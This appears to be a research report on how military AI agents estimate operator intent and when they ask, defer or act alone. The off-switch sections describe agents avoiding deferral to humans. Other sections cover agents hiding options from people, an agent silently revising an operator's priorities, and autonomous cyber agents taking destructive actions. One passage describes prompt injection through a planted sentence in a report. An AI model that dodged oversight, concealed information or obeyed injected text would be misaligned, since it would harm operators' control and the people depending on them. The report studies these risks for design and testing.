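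How much a question disrupts the operator also changes during a mission. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites research by Adamczyk and Bailey, who found that the effect of an interruption on a person's task depends on when it comes. A question that disrupts a drone pilot only slightly on the way to the target could be much more disruptive during a strike.

The problem becomes harder when several agents need the same person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models a manager whose software agents each handle a different purchase. An agent that lacks a specification can search old records, do other work or ask the manager. The model separately penalises searching, interrupting the manager, using the manager's time for an answer, and finishing late. If an agent finds the specification while its question is waiting, it withdraws the question.

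A drone's intent agent could search the chat log in the same way for a message showing that the pilot knows about the storm. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that such a message exists, and each search finds an existing message half the time. The first search has a 30 per cent chance of success. After one failure the chance falls to 21 per cent, and after two to 14 per cent, because each failure makes it more likely that there is no message. At some point the agent should stop searching and ask the pilot.

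Wang and colleagues found that an agent with other work to do can be better off asking early, because the person can answer while the work continues. They also proved that no rule based on each agent separately can always be optimal, because the best question to answer first depends on all the others waiting. Their method estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its average cost was within 0.07 per cent of the lowest possible and 18 to 31 per cent lower than the averages for three standard rules.

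The model treats the person's answers as always correct, which is optimistic for a pilot in the middle of a strike. But questions to drone crews also need to be coordinated. If the autopilot, route planner and health monitor each decide separately when to ask, the pilot may get three questions at once. An intent agent that already serves all of them could put their questions in order.

### Questions that fail as warnings

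A request for approval can also fail because the operator does not know why the agent is asking. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, gives the example of a warehouse robot about to take an item from a high shelf at speed. The robot's sensors show that the shelf's bracket has partly collapsed, but the operator cannot see this from the floor. She thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of a hazard. A safe retrieval is worth 430 and a hazardous one −840, so she expects

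0.70 × 430 − 0.30 × 840 = 49

and would let the robot continue. If the robot expects her to approve anyway, it gains nothing by asking, so it goes ahead and will probably bring down the stack. The result changes if the operator understands that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. She then treats the question as a warning and stops the robot.

In Tong's model, the robot can ask for approval but can't describe the bracket. Most real agents can give their reason, so a designer can avoid this problem by having the agent include its reason in the question. A pilot may say yes to "Continue on the planned route?" without thinking, whereas "There is a storm on the route in ten minutes. Continue?" gives the pilot the fact needed to decide. Participants in the experiment by Mercado and colleagues likewise made better decisions when they could see the agent's reasoning.

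The question also stops working as a warning if the agent asks too often. If the robot asked for approval before every retrieval, the operator would learn nothing about the bracket from being asked.

### How officers interpret intent when a plan fails

Army officers face the agent's problem when they have newer local information than the commander who wrote their orders. The field experiment that found 17 matches in 32 cases shows how they act on that information. *Communication of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems* (Shattuck and Woods, 2000) describes the experiment in detail.

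Four battalion commanders took part, each with four company commanders. The researchers tailored the two surprises, a blocked mission and an unexpectedly easy success, to each battalion's plans. The statement of intent contained enough information to guide a response to both surprises.

Each battalion commander first told the researchers how he expected his company commanders to respond. The company commanders then thought aloud on video as they decided what to do. The battalion commander watched the recordings and judged whether the responses matched his intent. Former battalion commanders also watched as neutral observers.

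The recordings show why six of the 17 matches were doubtful. In three cases, the company commander stayed in place, as the battalion commander wanted, but only because he had misunderstood the situation. In three others, the response was substantially different, but the battalion commander accepted it because the company commander was "thinking along the right lines". Without these six, the match rate falls from 53 to 34 per cent. An agent's designers could make the same mistake by assuming that the agent understood the operator's intent whenever the operator accepts its action.

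The successful company commanders began by working out where friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the procedures and the statement of intent in their orders, and recognised that they had to coordinate with neighbouring units before acting. The unsuccessful commanders generally did not mention the statement of intent. Some misread the situation or chose a manoeuvre they had no time to complete. A few refused to act without more information, and others stuck to their assigned mission even though an event nearby threatened the larger goal.

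Only 16 company commanders took part, and officers who consult the statement of intent may also be better at tactics in other ways. The study therefore does not prove that consulting it caused the better responses.

Shattuck and Woods relate these failures to two kinds of error from earlier research on nuclear power plants. The first is to keep following a procedure after the situation has changed, as when an autopilot follows its planned route into a storm. The second is to adapt without the knowledge needed to do so well, as when an autopilot turns away from the storm but has no information that a ground commander needs a view of the back gate. Making the agent follow its instructions more strictly makes the second error less likely but the first more likely.

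The form of the orders also contributed to the problem, because many statements of intent described a specific sequence of steps, which helped little once something unexpected blocked one of them. Shattuck and Woods argue that intent should instead set the boundaries of an acceptable solution and let the person on the spot choose within them. Schneider's ranked priorities and execution constraints have this form.

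They also suggest using hypothetical situations to check that subordinates have understood. Before take-off, a drone crew could ask the agent what it would do if a storm appeared on the route, and correct it if necessary.

### Why an agent may wait less for a better-informed person

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) proves that an agent should not always leave more decisions to a person who knows more, even if the agent wants exactly what the person wants.

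The model by Garber and colleagues extends a simpler game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017. An agent with one possible action can take it, shut itself down, or wait for a person to approve the action or switch the agent off. In the original game, the person is rational and knows everything the agent knows, so the agent never has a reason to avoid waiting. In the new version, the agent and the person may each have information that the other lacks. Garber and colleagues still assume that the two share the same payoffs, know the rules of the game and play the best possible pair of strategies. They also assume that the person is rational, that getting an answer does not reduce the payoff, and that the game lasts one round.

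In one example, an agent has some code to delete files from a person's computer. The computer runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability. The code is equally likely to be type A or type B, and only the agent can see which. The payoffs for running it are:

| Version | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

The payoff for not running the code is 0. If the person can see only the first digit of the version number, the best plan is for the agent always to wait and for the person to approve the code only on version 2.0. The average payoff over the six cases is then (3 + 3) / 6 = 1.

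Now the person can see the whole version number. The agent does best by running type A code immediately and waiting only if the code is type B. When the agent waits, the person can infer that the code is type B, so they approve it on versions 1.1 and 2.0 and block it on 1.0. The average payoff is (1 − 2 + 3 + 3 + 3) / 6 ≈ 1.33. If the agent always waited, the person could not tell the types apart, and the best average payoff would be 1.17.

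So the agent waits less when the person knows more, because the person can now infer from its waiting which type of code it has. As a result, the agent runs type A code on version 1.1 and loses 2 points, although together they had the information to prevent this. If the agent could tell the person the type, the person could make every decision and the average would rise to 1.67. In general, an agent that can communicate everything it has observed can always leave the decision to the person without loss. But Garber and colleagues also showed that adding a limited number of messages can make an agent wait less.

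Another of their results supports the information audit, which tests whether one side knows everything relevant that the other knows. If so, that side can make the decision alone without lowering the average payoff.

These proofs show that such cases exist, but Garber and colleagues leave open how often they arise in practice. The results are no reason to keep operators uninformed, because extra information never lowers the best average payoff that the operator and agent can achieve in this model. Real operators make mistakes and take time to answer, and an agent may be wrong about what they value.

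The example shows that giving an agent the operator's goals does not guarantee that it will leave decisions to the operator. Designers who want the operator to have the final say, for instance over firing a weapon, should make this a separate requirement, because better average outcomes cannot justify a strategy that sometimes kills the wrong person. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) sets a separate requirement of this kind by adding a small set of values to the agent's goals. It shows that these values are enough to guarantee, in an adapted version of the game, that the agent lets people correct it or shut it down.

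### Hiding one fact to convey another

An agent that shares a person's goals may still have a reason to hide information. Emmons and colleagues showed that it might do so to learn the person's preferences from their choice, or to pass on something it knows.

In their example, a person asks for a list of the available versions of a piece of software. Only some will work with the other programs on the computer. The agent knows which ones, but it can influence the person only by removing versions from the list. Suppose four versions are available and one is compatible. A person who sees all four and picks at random will succeed a quarter of the time. If the agent removes the three incompatible versions, the person will always succeed.

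Each removal hides the fact that the version is available. But a person who knows the agent's rule learns which version is compatible, and so gains more useful information overall. Emmons and colleagues therefore call the agent's behaviour interference rather than deception. They proved that the agent never needs to hide anything for this purpose if it can communicate freely with the person. They add that real messages take time and that people may misunderstand them.

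A drone's route planner does something similar if it leaves out routes that it rates as unsuitable, such as a detour that would bring the aircraft back with too little fuel in reserve. The pilot may know from a phone call that a relief aircraft is coming early, so the drone could go home sooner and the detour would be the best choice. But the pilot cannot choose a route that is not shown, and may not realise that one is missing. Showing the route in grey, labelled "low fuel reserve", would pass on the planner's information without hiding the option.

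Emmons and colleagues also simulated this trade-off. Each product in a list had one quality that only the person could see and another that only the assistant could see, and its value was the sum of the two. The assistant could hide a product to steer the person away from a poor choice, but this wasted what the person knew about that product. The more private information the assistant had, the stronger its incentive to hide products. The risk may therefore be greatest for the kind of agent Schneider describes, which has more data about the environment than its operator does.

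An agent might also leave out detail because people make mistakes. In another of their examples, a person chooses between two settings for a command. The better one is worth either 1 or 7 and the other is worth 0. A manual gives the exact values, while a summary only identifies the better setting, which is worth 4 on average. The model assumes that people choose more carefully when they think more is at stake. With one choice of model parameters, people who read the summary average about 3.93 and those who read the manual 3.86. This small advantage supports short displays, but the pilot should still be able to open the full details.

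### Initiative and obedience

Armed forces have long argued about how far subordinates should depart from their orders. IDA, a US defence research institute, gives the example of Admiral Nelson at Trafalgar in 1805. Nelson explained his intent to his captains rather than insisting that they obey every signal from his flagship. He told them that if they could not see or understand a signal, they could not go far wrong by placing their ship alongside an enemy's.

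Ryan's *Initiative and Intent*, a US Army monograph from the late 1990s, traces the growing importance of initiative to the 18th century, when faster and more dispersed fighting forced commanders to decentralise decisions. The Mitchell Institute's *Distributed Judgment* (2026) argues similarly that today's air forces should give people at the point of action authority to decide, while the whole force shares an understanding of the situation. Prepared plans are often inadequate. In a study of technicians working with an expert system, cited by Shattuck and Woods, correct solutions departed from the planned procedure in 78 per cent of cases.

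*Game Theory for Human–Machine Teaming*, an article in the Australian Army Journal, extends this argument to machines. It proposes that machines form their own estimates of the situation and choose actions that achieve the commander's intent, while humans remain in command. But it warns that most existing AI technologies cannot plan actions, such as contacting a commander, to resolve their own uncertainty. The methods of Nguyen-Hien and Wang address part of this problem, though neither group tested its method on a military crew.

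Nelson's captains needed authority to act on their own partly because smoke and distance could hide his signals. A drone's agents can usually reach the pilot within seconds, so they have less reason to act without asking. The captains also shared years of training and experience with Nelson, but the company commanders in Shattuck's experiment had a shared doctrine and still often failed to match their superior's intent. An agent therefore has the strongest case for acting on its own when it cannot reach the operator in time, for example after a drone loses its control link.

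Initiative can also make it harder to coordinate a team. In the 1956 Sinai campaign, the Israeli general Moshe Dayan gave his brigade commanders great freedom in how they advanced. On one occasion, a brigade watched while two others fought to capture an objective. Software agents could also interfere with each other. If the autopilot turns away from a storm just as the sensor tracker zooms in on a car, the crew could lose track of the car even though both actions may be sensible.

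Schneider favours obedience in that his intent agent represents the operator's priorities "whether they are appropriate or inappropriate" for the situation. He assumes the operator is properly in control, and leaves agents that criticise the operator outside the scope of his design.

If the intent agent tried to improve the pilot's priorities before publishing them, without telling the pilot, the autopilot and route planner would receive a mixture of the pilot's priorities and the software's changes to them. The pilot could not tell which was which, and would find it harder to correct a wrong estimate. The operator may also have reasons that are missing from the agent's data. For example, a pilot may put speed above everything else because soldiers under fire have called for help, and an agent with no record of the call may classify that choice as reckless.

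The design is weak when the operator's priorities are mistaken, because an accurate description of them leads every agent to make the same mistake. If a pilot ranks arrival time first without knowing about a storm on the route, the autopilot and route planner will both help the aircraft reach the storm sooner.

Designers can reduce this problem without letting the intent agent judge the operator. The intent agent can report the pilot's priorities as they are, while a separate warning agent checks whether the pilot is missing a fact that could change them. Telling the pilot about the storm fills a gap in knowledge without criticising the pilot for valuing punctuality. If the pilot understands the warning and still wants to continue, the agents should follow that decision, within the limits that the crew and designers have set.

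The crew can agree on some of those limits before take-off. For example, a play could permit the autopilot to turn away from bad weather if the pilot does not answer within 30 seconds, except while the camera is following a suspect. The pilot would know when the aircraft might turn by itself. Schneider's hard execution constraints are stricter because the operator cannot override them. Designers should reserve them for actions that no informed operator would have a good reason to order, since the agents will refuse the order even when the operator knows something they do not.

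## Adapting the method to command posts and network defence, and testing it before use

The two or three members of a drone crew can agree on such limits before take-off. A command post may have dozens of officers, at different levels and on different shifts, directing the same software. An agent there has to estimate what each officer wants and work out whose priorities apply to a particular decision.

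### Combining several people's intent

Madison, Novoseller and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scalable Interactive Machine Learning for Future Command and Control* that most methods for learning from human feedback either use one person's feedback or treat several people's feedback as if it came from one person.

Treating several people as one can produce an order that the person in charge does not want. Suppose three officers rank the priorities for the company that has to find a way round an impassable bridge:

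| | Arrive on time | Stay under cover | Save fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battalion commander | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Company commander | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Logistics officer | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Average rank | 2.00 | 1.67 | 2.33 |

Cover ranks first in the average, so the agent would choose the covered road and the company would arrive late. But the battalion commander may have set the arrival time because another unit's attack depends on it.

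Armies settle such conflicts by authority. An intent agent in a command post therefore needs to record who set each priority, which decisions it covers and when it expires. The battalion commander's deadline would rule out slow routes, and the company commander's preference for cover would determine the choice among the rest. If the deadline is in 60 minutes and the covered road takes 70 minutes but the exposed road takes 45, the agent should tell both officers about the conflict. The company commander may not know why the deadline matters, and the battalion commander may be unaware that only the exposed road is fast enough to meet it.

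A junior officer may have a fact that nobody else has, so authority does not settle everything. For example, the logistics officer may rank fuel first after hearing that the next delivery is not coming. Madison and colleagues list how to pass on critical information held by a minority as an open problem. An agent could treat an unusual ranking as a possible sign that the officer knows something it does not, and ask about it, as it might ask a pilot about an unexplained turn.

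Orders also pass through several levels of command. Madison and colleagues found that hierarchical learning methods typically have only two levels, and that people give feedback at just one of them. If two successive levels each had the 53 per cent match rate from Shattuck's experiment, and the errors were independent, about 28 per cent of responses would match at both.

Shift changes cause another problem. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that maintains a picture of the ships and aircraft around a naval force. The agent passes its inferences and the sensor reports to the next watch without marking which is which. An intent agent that did this would attribute the previous officer's priorities to the new officer. It should label those priorities as inherited and ask the new officer to confirm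 or replace them.

### Agents that choose their own sources

The naval agent also chooses which ships and aircraft to query, based on its own assessment of gaps in the picture. Richard and colleagues argue that this gives the agent part of the commander's authority, because its choice of sources determines what information the commander has.

An agent with an estimate of the commander's intent would probably use it to choose which sources to query, which could make a wrong estimate look right. Suppose a commander asks twice about the northern flank. The agent infers that the north matters most to the commander and sends eight of every ten queries there. It finds more activity in the north because it looks there more often, so the commander asks about the north again. The commander might have cared more about the south if the display had shown what was happening there.

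Designers could reserve a fixed share of queries for areas that rank low on the agent's list, and show on the map when the agent last checked each area. Operators could then distinguish areas the agent has not checked from areas where it checked and found no activity.

### The Agent Network programme

The US military is now buying agents for this kind of work. MeriTalk reported that the military launched its Agent Network programme on June 25, 2026. The programme is the second of seven projects in the military's AI strategy, which also covers AI-powered swarms, according to the Department of War's *Release of the War Department’s AI Acceleration Strategy*.

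The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office leads the programme with the US commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. The programme builds on work by the companies Palantir and Lumbra. The department says the agents do not select or strike targets autonomously and commanders remain in charge of every decision.

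The release does not explain how the agents will estimate what a commander wants. Even if a human makes every final choice, a wrong estimate could keep the best course of action off the commander's list.

Errors could also spread widely. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Palantir's work underpins the Maven Smart System, an existing military AI platform with more than 100,000 users. In *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Defense One, 2026), an intelligence security official from outside the Agent Network programme said that many defence offices were starting to use agents. The official called tracking every agent's performance a major challenge and said that governing all of them would be nearly impossible.

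The department has promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" during development and fielding, but its release gives no results.

### Isolating a server during a live operation

The gap between what an agent can read and what a person can read is largest in network defence, as the Illinois centre's 115 million alerts showed. But network traffic often does not reveal why a machine matters. For example, a server that sends a few small files an hour may be supplying maps to a convoy.

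A list of important services also goes out of date quickly. Salmond, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Cyber C2*, argue that operations on computer networks are difficult to control because they are varied, easy to change and fast. A server may become essential when someone moves a service to it, and stop being essential an hour later.

Suppose this map server starts sending data to an unfamiliar address while the convoy is on the road. The agent must balance containment (stopping the intruder), continuity (keeping the maps available) and evidence (learning how the intruder got in). The table scores three responses on each priority from 0 to 1, with higher scores better. A security analyst ranks containment first, then evidence, then continuity. The officer running the convoy ranks continuity first, then containment, then evidence. The last two columns weight each person's first, second and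 third priorities at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

| Response | Containment | Continuity | Evidence | Analyst's total | Convoy officer's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the server | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| Block the unfamiliar address | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Leave it running and record the traffic | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

The analyst's ranking leads to disconnection, while the convoy officer's leads to blocking the address. Blocking keeps the maps available but lets the intruder try another route out.

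Now suppose the agent correctly adopts the convoy officer's ranking but has no record that the convoy uses this server. It might give disconnection a score of 0.9 for continuity instead of 0. The total for disconnection would then rise to 0.87, and the agent would cut off the convoy's maps. The agent would still get a perfect score on a test that measured only how well it estimated priorities.

### Choosing a response from stated preferences

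If operators state in advance how bad each outcome would be, the software doesn't have to infer their priorities. *A Model-Based, Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Automated Cyber Response* (Booker and Musman, 2020) tests this in simulation. The simplest network has four machines. Two are targets, and an intruder has to take over one of the other two to reach them. Sensors report whether each machine is safe but are sometimes wrong, so the software estimates the probability of every combination of safe and compromised machines.

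The defender gains 10 points for every step in which both targets are safe and loses 800 if the intruder takes one. Resetting one of the intermediate machines costs 30 points, and resetting the whole network costs 50. Looking only one step ahead, resetting a machine is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of losing a target by more than

30 / 800 = 3.75 percentage points.

If the machine supports a live operation and the operator raises the penalty for a reset to 400, the threshold rises to 50 percentage points. An alert that would justify a reset at another time could therefore justify waiting during the operation.

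Booker and Musman link these costs to the mission with a model of which activities depend on which machines. The model reduces attacks to six effects, such as interrupting a service or changing or intercepting its data. For the map server, it would show that the convoy depends on the maps, information that the agent in the example lacked.

A second simulation shows that the outcome depends on which actions the software can take. An intruder steals a user's login details and uses them to reach a file server. If the software can only restore the server, the intruder can attack it again. If the software can also disable the stolen account, it selects that action unless the disruption would be too great. Judging the disruption may require someone who knows the operation, for example if the account belongs to the officer directing the convoy.

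Stated preferences are easier to check than inferred ones, but the plans that follow from them can be hard to understand. Even for these simplified networks, some of the best plans had more than 100,000 decision points. An analyst could check the point values and a sample of the resulting actions, but not the whole plan. Booker and Musman chose their point values "somewhat arbitrarily", and a real organisation would have to agree on its own values. These also need updating when the mission changes. An intent agent could help by suggesting a larger penalty for interruption once the convoy leaves.

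### Defending a vehicle without a link to its operators

Sometimes the agent cannot ask anyone. A NATO research group that started work in 2016 designed an agent for vehicles, ships and drones that have no security expert on board and may lose their radio link to enemy jamming. Kott, Théron and colleagues (2019), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0*, describe how it would work:

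1. The agent compares the state of the vehicle's computers with patterns it has learned, and looks for signs of an attack.
2. It draws up possible responses.
3. It checks them against its goals and any constraints, removes unsuitable actions and adds precautions.
4. It carries out the chosen plan, watches the effects and adjusts the plan if necessary.

The agent can also consult other agents or a human controller when communications allow, and learn from the results.

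Operator intent matters most in the third step. Kott and colleagues accept that the agent might "break" a friendly computer or delete important data, and argue that designers must weigh this risk against the damage an enemy could do. The agent is allowed to take destructive actions only on its own computer and within rules of engagement. These rules resemble Schneider's hard execution constraints, but they do not specify which of several permitted responses the crew would prefer.

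In one of the group's examples, malware enters a parked vehicle through maintenance equipment, scans the vehicle's network and breaks into the system that handles battlefield information. The agents detect the scan and alert one another. The agent protecting the radio blocks changes to the radio's settings, and the agents then isolate the affected systems. Isolation does little harm because the vehicle is not on a mission. If the vehicle were under fire, the same response could leave the crew without a radio or a map.

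The agent therefore needs the crew's priorities before it loses contact, and a time limit after which it should stop relying on them. Storing or publishing the priorities is also risky, because the group's design requires the agent to hide from malware. An intruder who read "evidence first, containment last" would learn that the defenders planned to keep watching. Designers would have to protect the list of priorities as carefully as the agent itself.

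The US Army is pursuing agents for its wider networks. Its Project Griffin aims to build agents that read the army's network sensors and automatically act against attackers (*Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs*, August 2026). In October 2026, *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* reported that an army task force had "mapped out" a whole network protection team made up of agents, including network analysts.

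Few, if any, published studies seem to measure how many attacks such agents stop on military networks, or how many legitimate services they interrupt by mistake. The available numbers come mostly from simulations such as Booker and Musman's, so they cannot show how well the agents handle an analyst's changing priorities.

### When an intruder falsifies the data

An army official involved in Project Griffin warned that attackers could target the agents themselves. Attackers may be able to misuse an agent without taking control of it, for example by forging alerts about a healthy server so that the agent disconnects it.

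Suppose the agent starts with a 10 per cent chance that an intruder controls the map server. Two sensors each raise an alert 90 per cent of the time if this is true and 5 per cent of the time if it is false. If both raise an alert and their errors are independent, the odds become

1/9 × 18 × 18 = 36 to 1, or about 97 per cent.

If both sensors read the same log file, the second alert adds nothing, and the probability that the server is compromised is only 67 per cent. Suppose there is also a 20 per cent chance that, if the server is healthy, an intruder elsewhere is forging entries in that file. The chance of an alert from a healthy server then rises from 5 to 24 per cent, and the probability of compromise falls to 29 per cent. The same two alerts can therefore justify very different responses. Booker and Musman's planner assumes that sensor errors are independent, which is reasonable for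 random faults but unsafe if one intruder can alter several sensors.

Falsified data can also distort the estimate of intent. If a colleague has told the analyst by phone that the alerts are fake, the analyst will ignore them. An agent that trusts the alerts may conclude that the analyst cares little about containment, and may then respond more slowly to the next real attack.

Agents that use language models are also vulnerable because, as Richard and colleagues point out, these models may treat text in a retrieved document as an instruction. An intruder could hide a sentence such as "continuity now comes first" in a report. The agent should therefore accept a change of priorities only from an identified person through a channel that an intruder cannot write to.

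### An acceptance test

Before anyone relies on an intent estimator, its designers should test it with people who will use it, in situations that they did not use for training. They should set the pass marks first. The test needs six parts:

| What to test | How to test it | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Pause exercises and ask operators to rank their priorities | The estimate is no closer than a fixed average ranking |
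| Calibration | Compare the agent's stated confidence with how often it is right | It is right 70 per cent of the time when it claims 90 |
| Response to change | Change one important event and keep everything else the same | The convoy leaves, but the estimate stays the same |
| An unaware operator | Hide a fact from the operator but leave it in the agent's data | The agent infers a new priority instead of reporting the fact |
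| Missing or false data | Remove a data feed, delay it or forge its contents | The agent disconnects a healthy server |
| Whole-team performance | Compare teams with and without the intent agent | The estimate is accurate, but the team works no faster or better |

To test accuracy, designers should hold out whole scenarios and whole people, which is a stricter test than Schneider's. In the server example, they should also check the action that follows from each estimate, because Schneider's divergence would give the same score to a harmless mistake and one that cuts off the convoy. With only three priorities, the divergence can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, and half of all possible rankings score the maximum.

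An overconfident agent may skip a question it should ask, as in the storm example. Schneider's forest gives no confidence level, so designers would have to add one, perhaps based on how many of its trees agree.

**An unaware operator.** The experimenter should also reverse this test by telling the analyst by phone that the convoy depends on the server and giving the agent no record of the call. When the analyst declines to disconnect the server, the agent should consider that the analyst may know something it does not. An agent that passes only the first version may attribute every disagreement to the operator's ignorance.

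When an agent is tested with missing or false data, dangerous failures may be too rare for a short test to reveal. If it handles 30 forged alerts without disconnecting a healthy server, its true failure rate could still be almost 10 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. With 300 alerts and no such failure, the upper limit falls to about 1 per cent. These limits apply only to the kinds of forgery the testers thought to include.

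To test whole-team performance, designers should compare the full system with no intent agent and with two simpler versions. In one, the operator states priorities once and the software shares them with every agent. In the other, the software always publishes the same average ranking. If teams do as well with either simpler version, inferring the operator's priorities has added nothing.

Small improvements will need many trials to detect. Suppose mission times have a standard deviation of six minutes. With nine missions under each condition, the standard error of the difference is 6 × √(2/9) ≈ 2.8 minutes, so a three-minute saving could easily be due to chance. With 100 missions under each, the standard error falls to about 0.85 minutes. Richard and colleagues cite a study in which seven of ten recent methods for coordinating agents had effects smaller than the normal variation between runs.

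A test should also include every agent that will use the intent estimate, because testing agents separately can miss risks that arise when they are used together. Richard and colleagues describe an experiment, not set in a command post, in which two language models each produced unsafe results in less than 3 per cent of attacks. An attacker who used both models together succeeded 43 per cent of the time.

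### What the 2026 review of testing found

To find out how far such tests can justify using an agent, Richard and colleagues examined 26 documents, mostly from the US, Britain and NATO, and extracted 240 practices for testing military AI. They also interviewed about a dozen experts. They identified eight assumptions behind these practices, all of which agents weaken:

| Assumption | How an agent can break it |
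|---|---|
| Testers can divide behaviour into types and test a sample of each | Two orders to move a unit look alike, but one leaves the main attack unprotected |
| Testers can specify the inputs in advance | The agent chooses its own sources during the mission |
| The agent's connections to other systems stay fixed | An ally joins the operation and connects its own agents |
| Repeated trials come from the same stable process | A small early difference changes every later step |
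| Results stay valid until someone changes the system | The agent's stored memories change its behaviour without a software update |
| The objective stays fixed | The agent changes its priorities as the situation develops |
| Tests of the parts predict how the whole will behave | Agents planning supplies and strikes assume different timetables |
| A person can supervise the system | Recommendations arrive faster than an officer can check them |

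Assuming a fixed objective is especially awkward for intent estimation, because an intent agent is supposed to change its estimate when the commander's priorities change. Richard and colleagues note that a correct change in the estimate and a misreading of the commander can produce the same visible action. Schneider's published ranking would help because a tester could compare it directly with the commander's own ranking instead of judging only what the other agents did.

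The review concludes that test results can satisfy every formal requirement without showing how an agent will behave in use. It proposes ten narrower claims that testers might be able to support, for example that an agent is reliable in one defined role, or that software checks its most dangerous actions against fixed rules. An intent estimator might pass tests for choosing detours on surveillance flights but remain untested for strikes.

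Richard and colleagues assessed possible tests for the first seven assumptions but not for human supervision. They explain that supervision depends on the operator as well as the system, and that testing it requires experiments with people, which were outside their review. Testers also need to know how reliable a system is before they can judge whether people trust it too much. Omitting supervision is reasonable in a review of documents, but Schneider's design depends on operators noticing and correcting wrong estimates.

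A rising approval rate doesn't show whether the agent has improved or officers have stopped checking its recommendations. An exercise can distinguish the two by including deliberate errors in the recommendations. If ten of 100 recommendations are wrong and an officer approves 98, the officer has missed at least eight errors.

The review covers only public documents, so it may miss better methods in classified programmes. Its account of how agents weaken the eight assumptions is mostly reasoning from how agents and tests work, without experiments to confirm it.

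### When to retrain or withdraw an agent

An agent that passes can still become unreliable as its memory, its users or the network changes. Richard and colleagues suggest measuring its normal variation before use, so that operators can recognise unusual behaviour later. They also suggest keeping a frozen copy of the approved version and occasionally giving it the same inputs as the agent in service. If the two outputs differ by more than the normal variation, accumulated memory may have changed the behaviour of the agent in service.

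A frozen copy cannot detect every problem. If a new commander has different priorities, both versions may still give the old ones and agree perfectly, so the organisation also needs to collect new rankings from its officers from time to time.

It should compare the results with those from the acceptance test, because a baseline that keeps updating can hide a gradual worsening. Suppose average divergence is 0.20 when the agent enters service and rises by 0.01 a week. An alarm set to sound when divergence rises by more than 0.05 in a week will never sound, even when divergence reaches 0.40 after 20 weeks, whereas one that measures the rise from the original 0.20 will sound in the sixth week.

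Different signs call for different responses:

| Sign in service | Suggested response |
|---|---|
| Operators correct the estimate much more often | Find out why, then collect new rankings and retrain if priorities have changed |
| Operators almost never correct it | Run an exercise with deliberate mistakes |
| Stated confidence no longer matches accuracy | Recalibrate, and make the agent ask before acting until it passes again |
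| The agent and its frozen copy disagree | Restore the approved version and examine the stored memory |
| A new unit, tool or data source joins | Repeat the parts of the test that it affects |
| The agent breaks a hard limit, or an intruder has altered its data or memory | Withdraw it immediately |

Monitoring needs a threshold for the number of corrections that prompts an investigation. If operators corrected 5 per cent of estimates during acceptance testing and that rate has not changed, the probability of 12 or more corrections in the next 100 estimates is below 1 per cent, assuming the corrections are independent. That many corrections would be a good reason to investigate, but retraining the agent might not help. The cause might be a missing data feed, which retraining would not fix, and if an intruder has altered the data, retraining on it could make the agent worse.

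Nobody has established which thresholds should trigger retesting, a return to an earlier version or withdrawal, and Richard and colleagues list this among the main unsolved problems. Until researchers have better evidence, each organisation will have to set its own thresholds before the agent enters service and name the person who can withdraw it. Operators also need regular practice without the agent, since they may have to take over during an attack.
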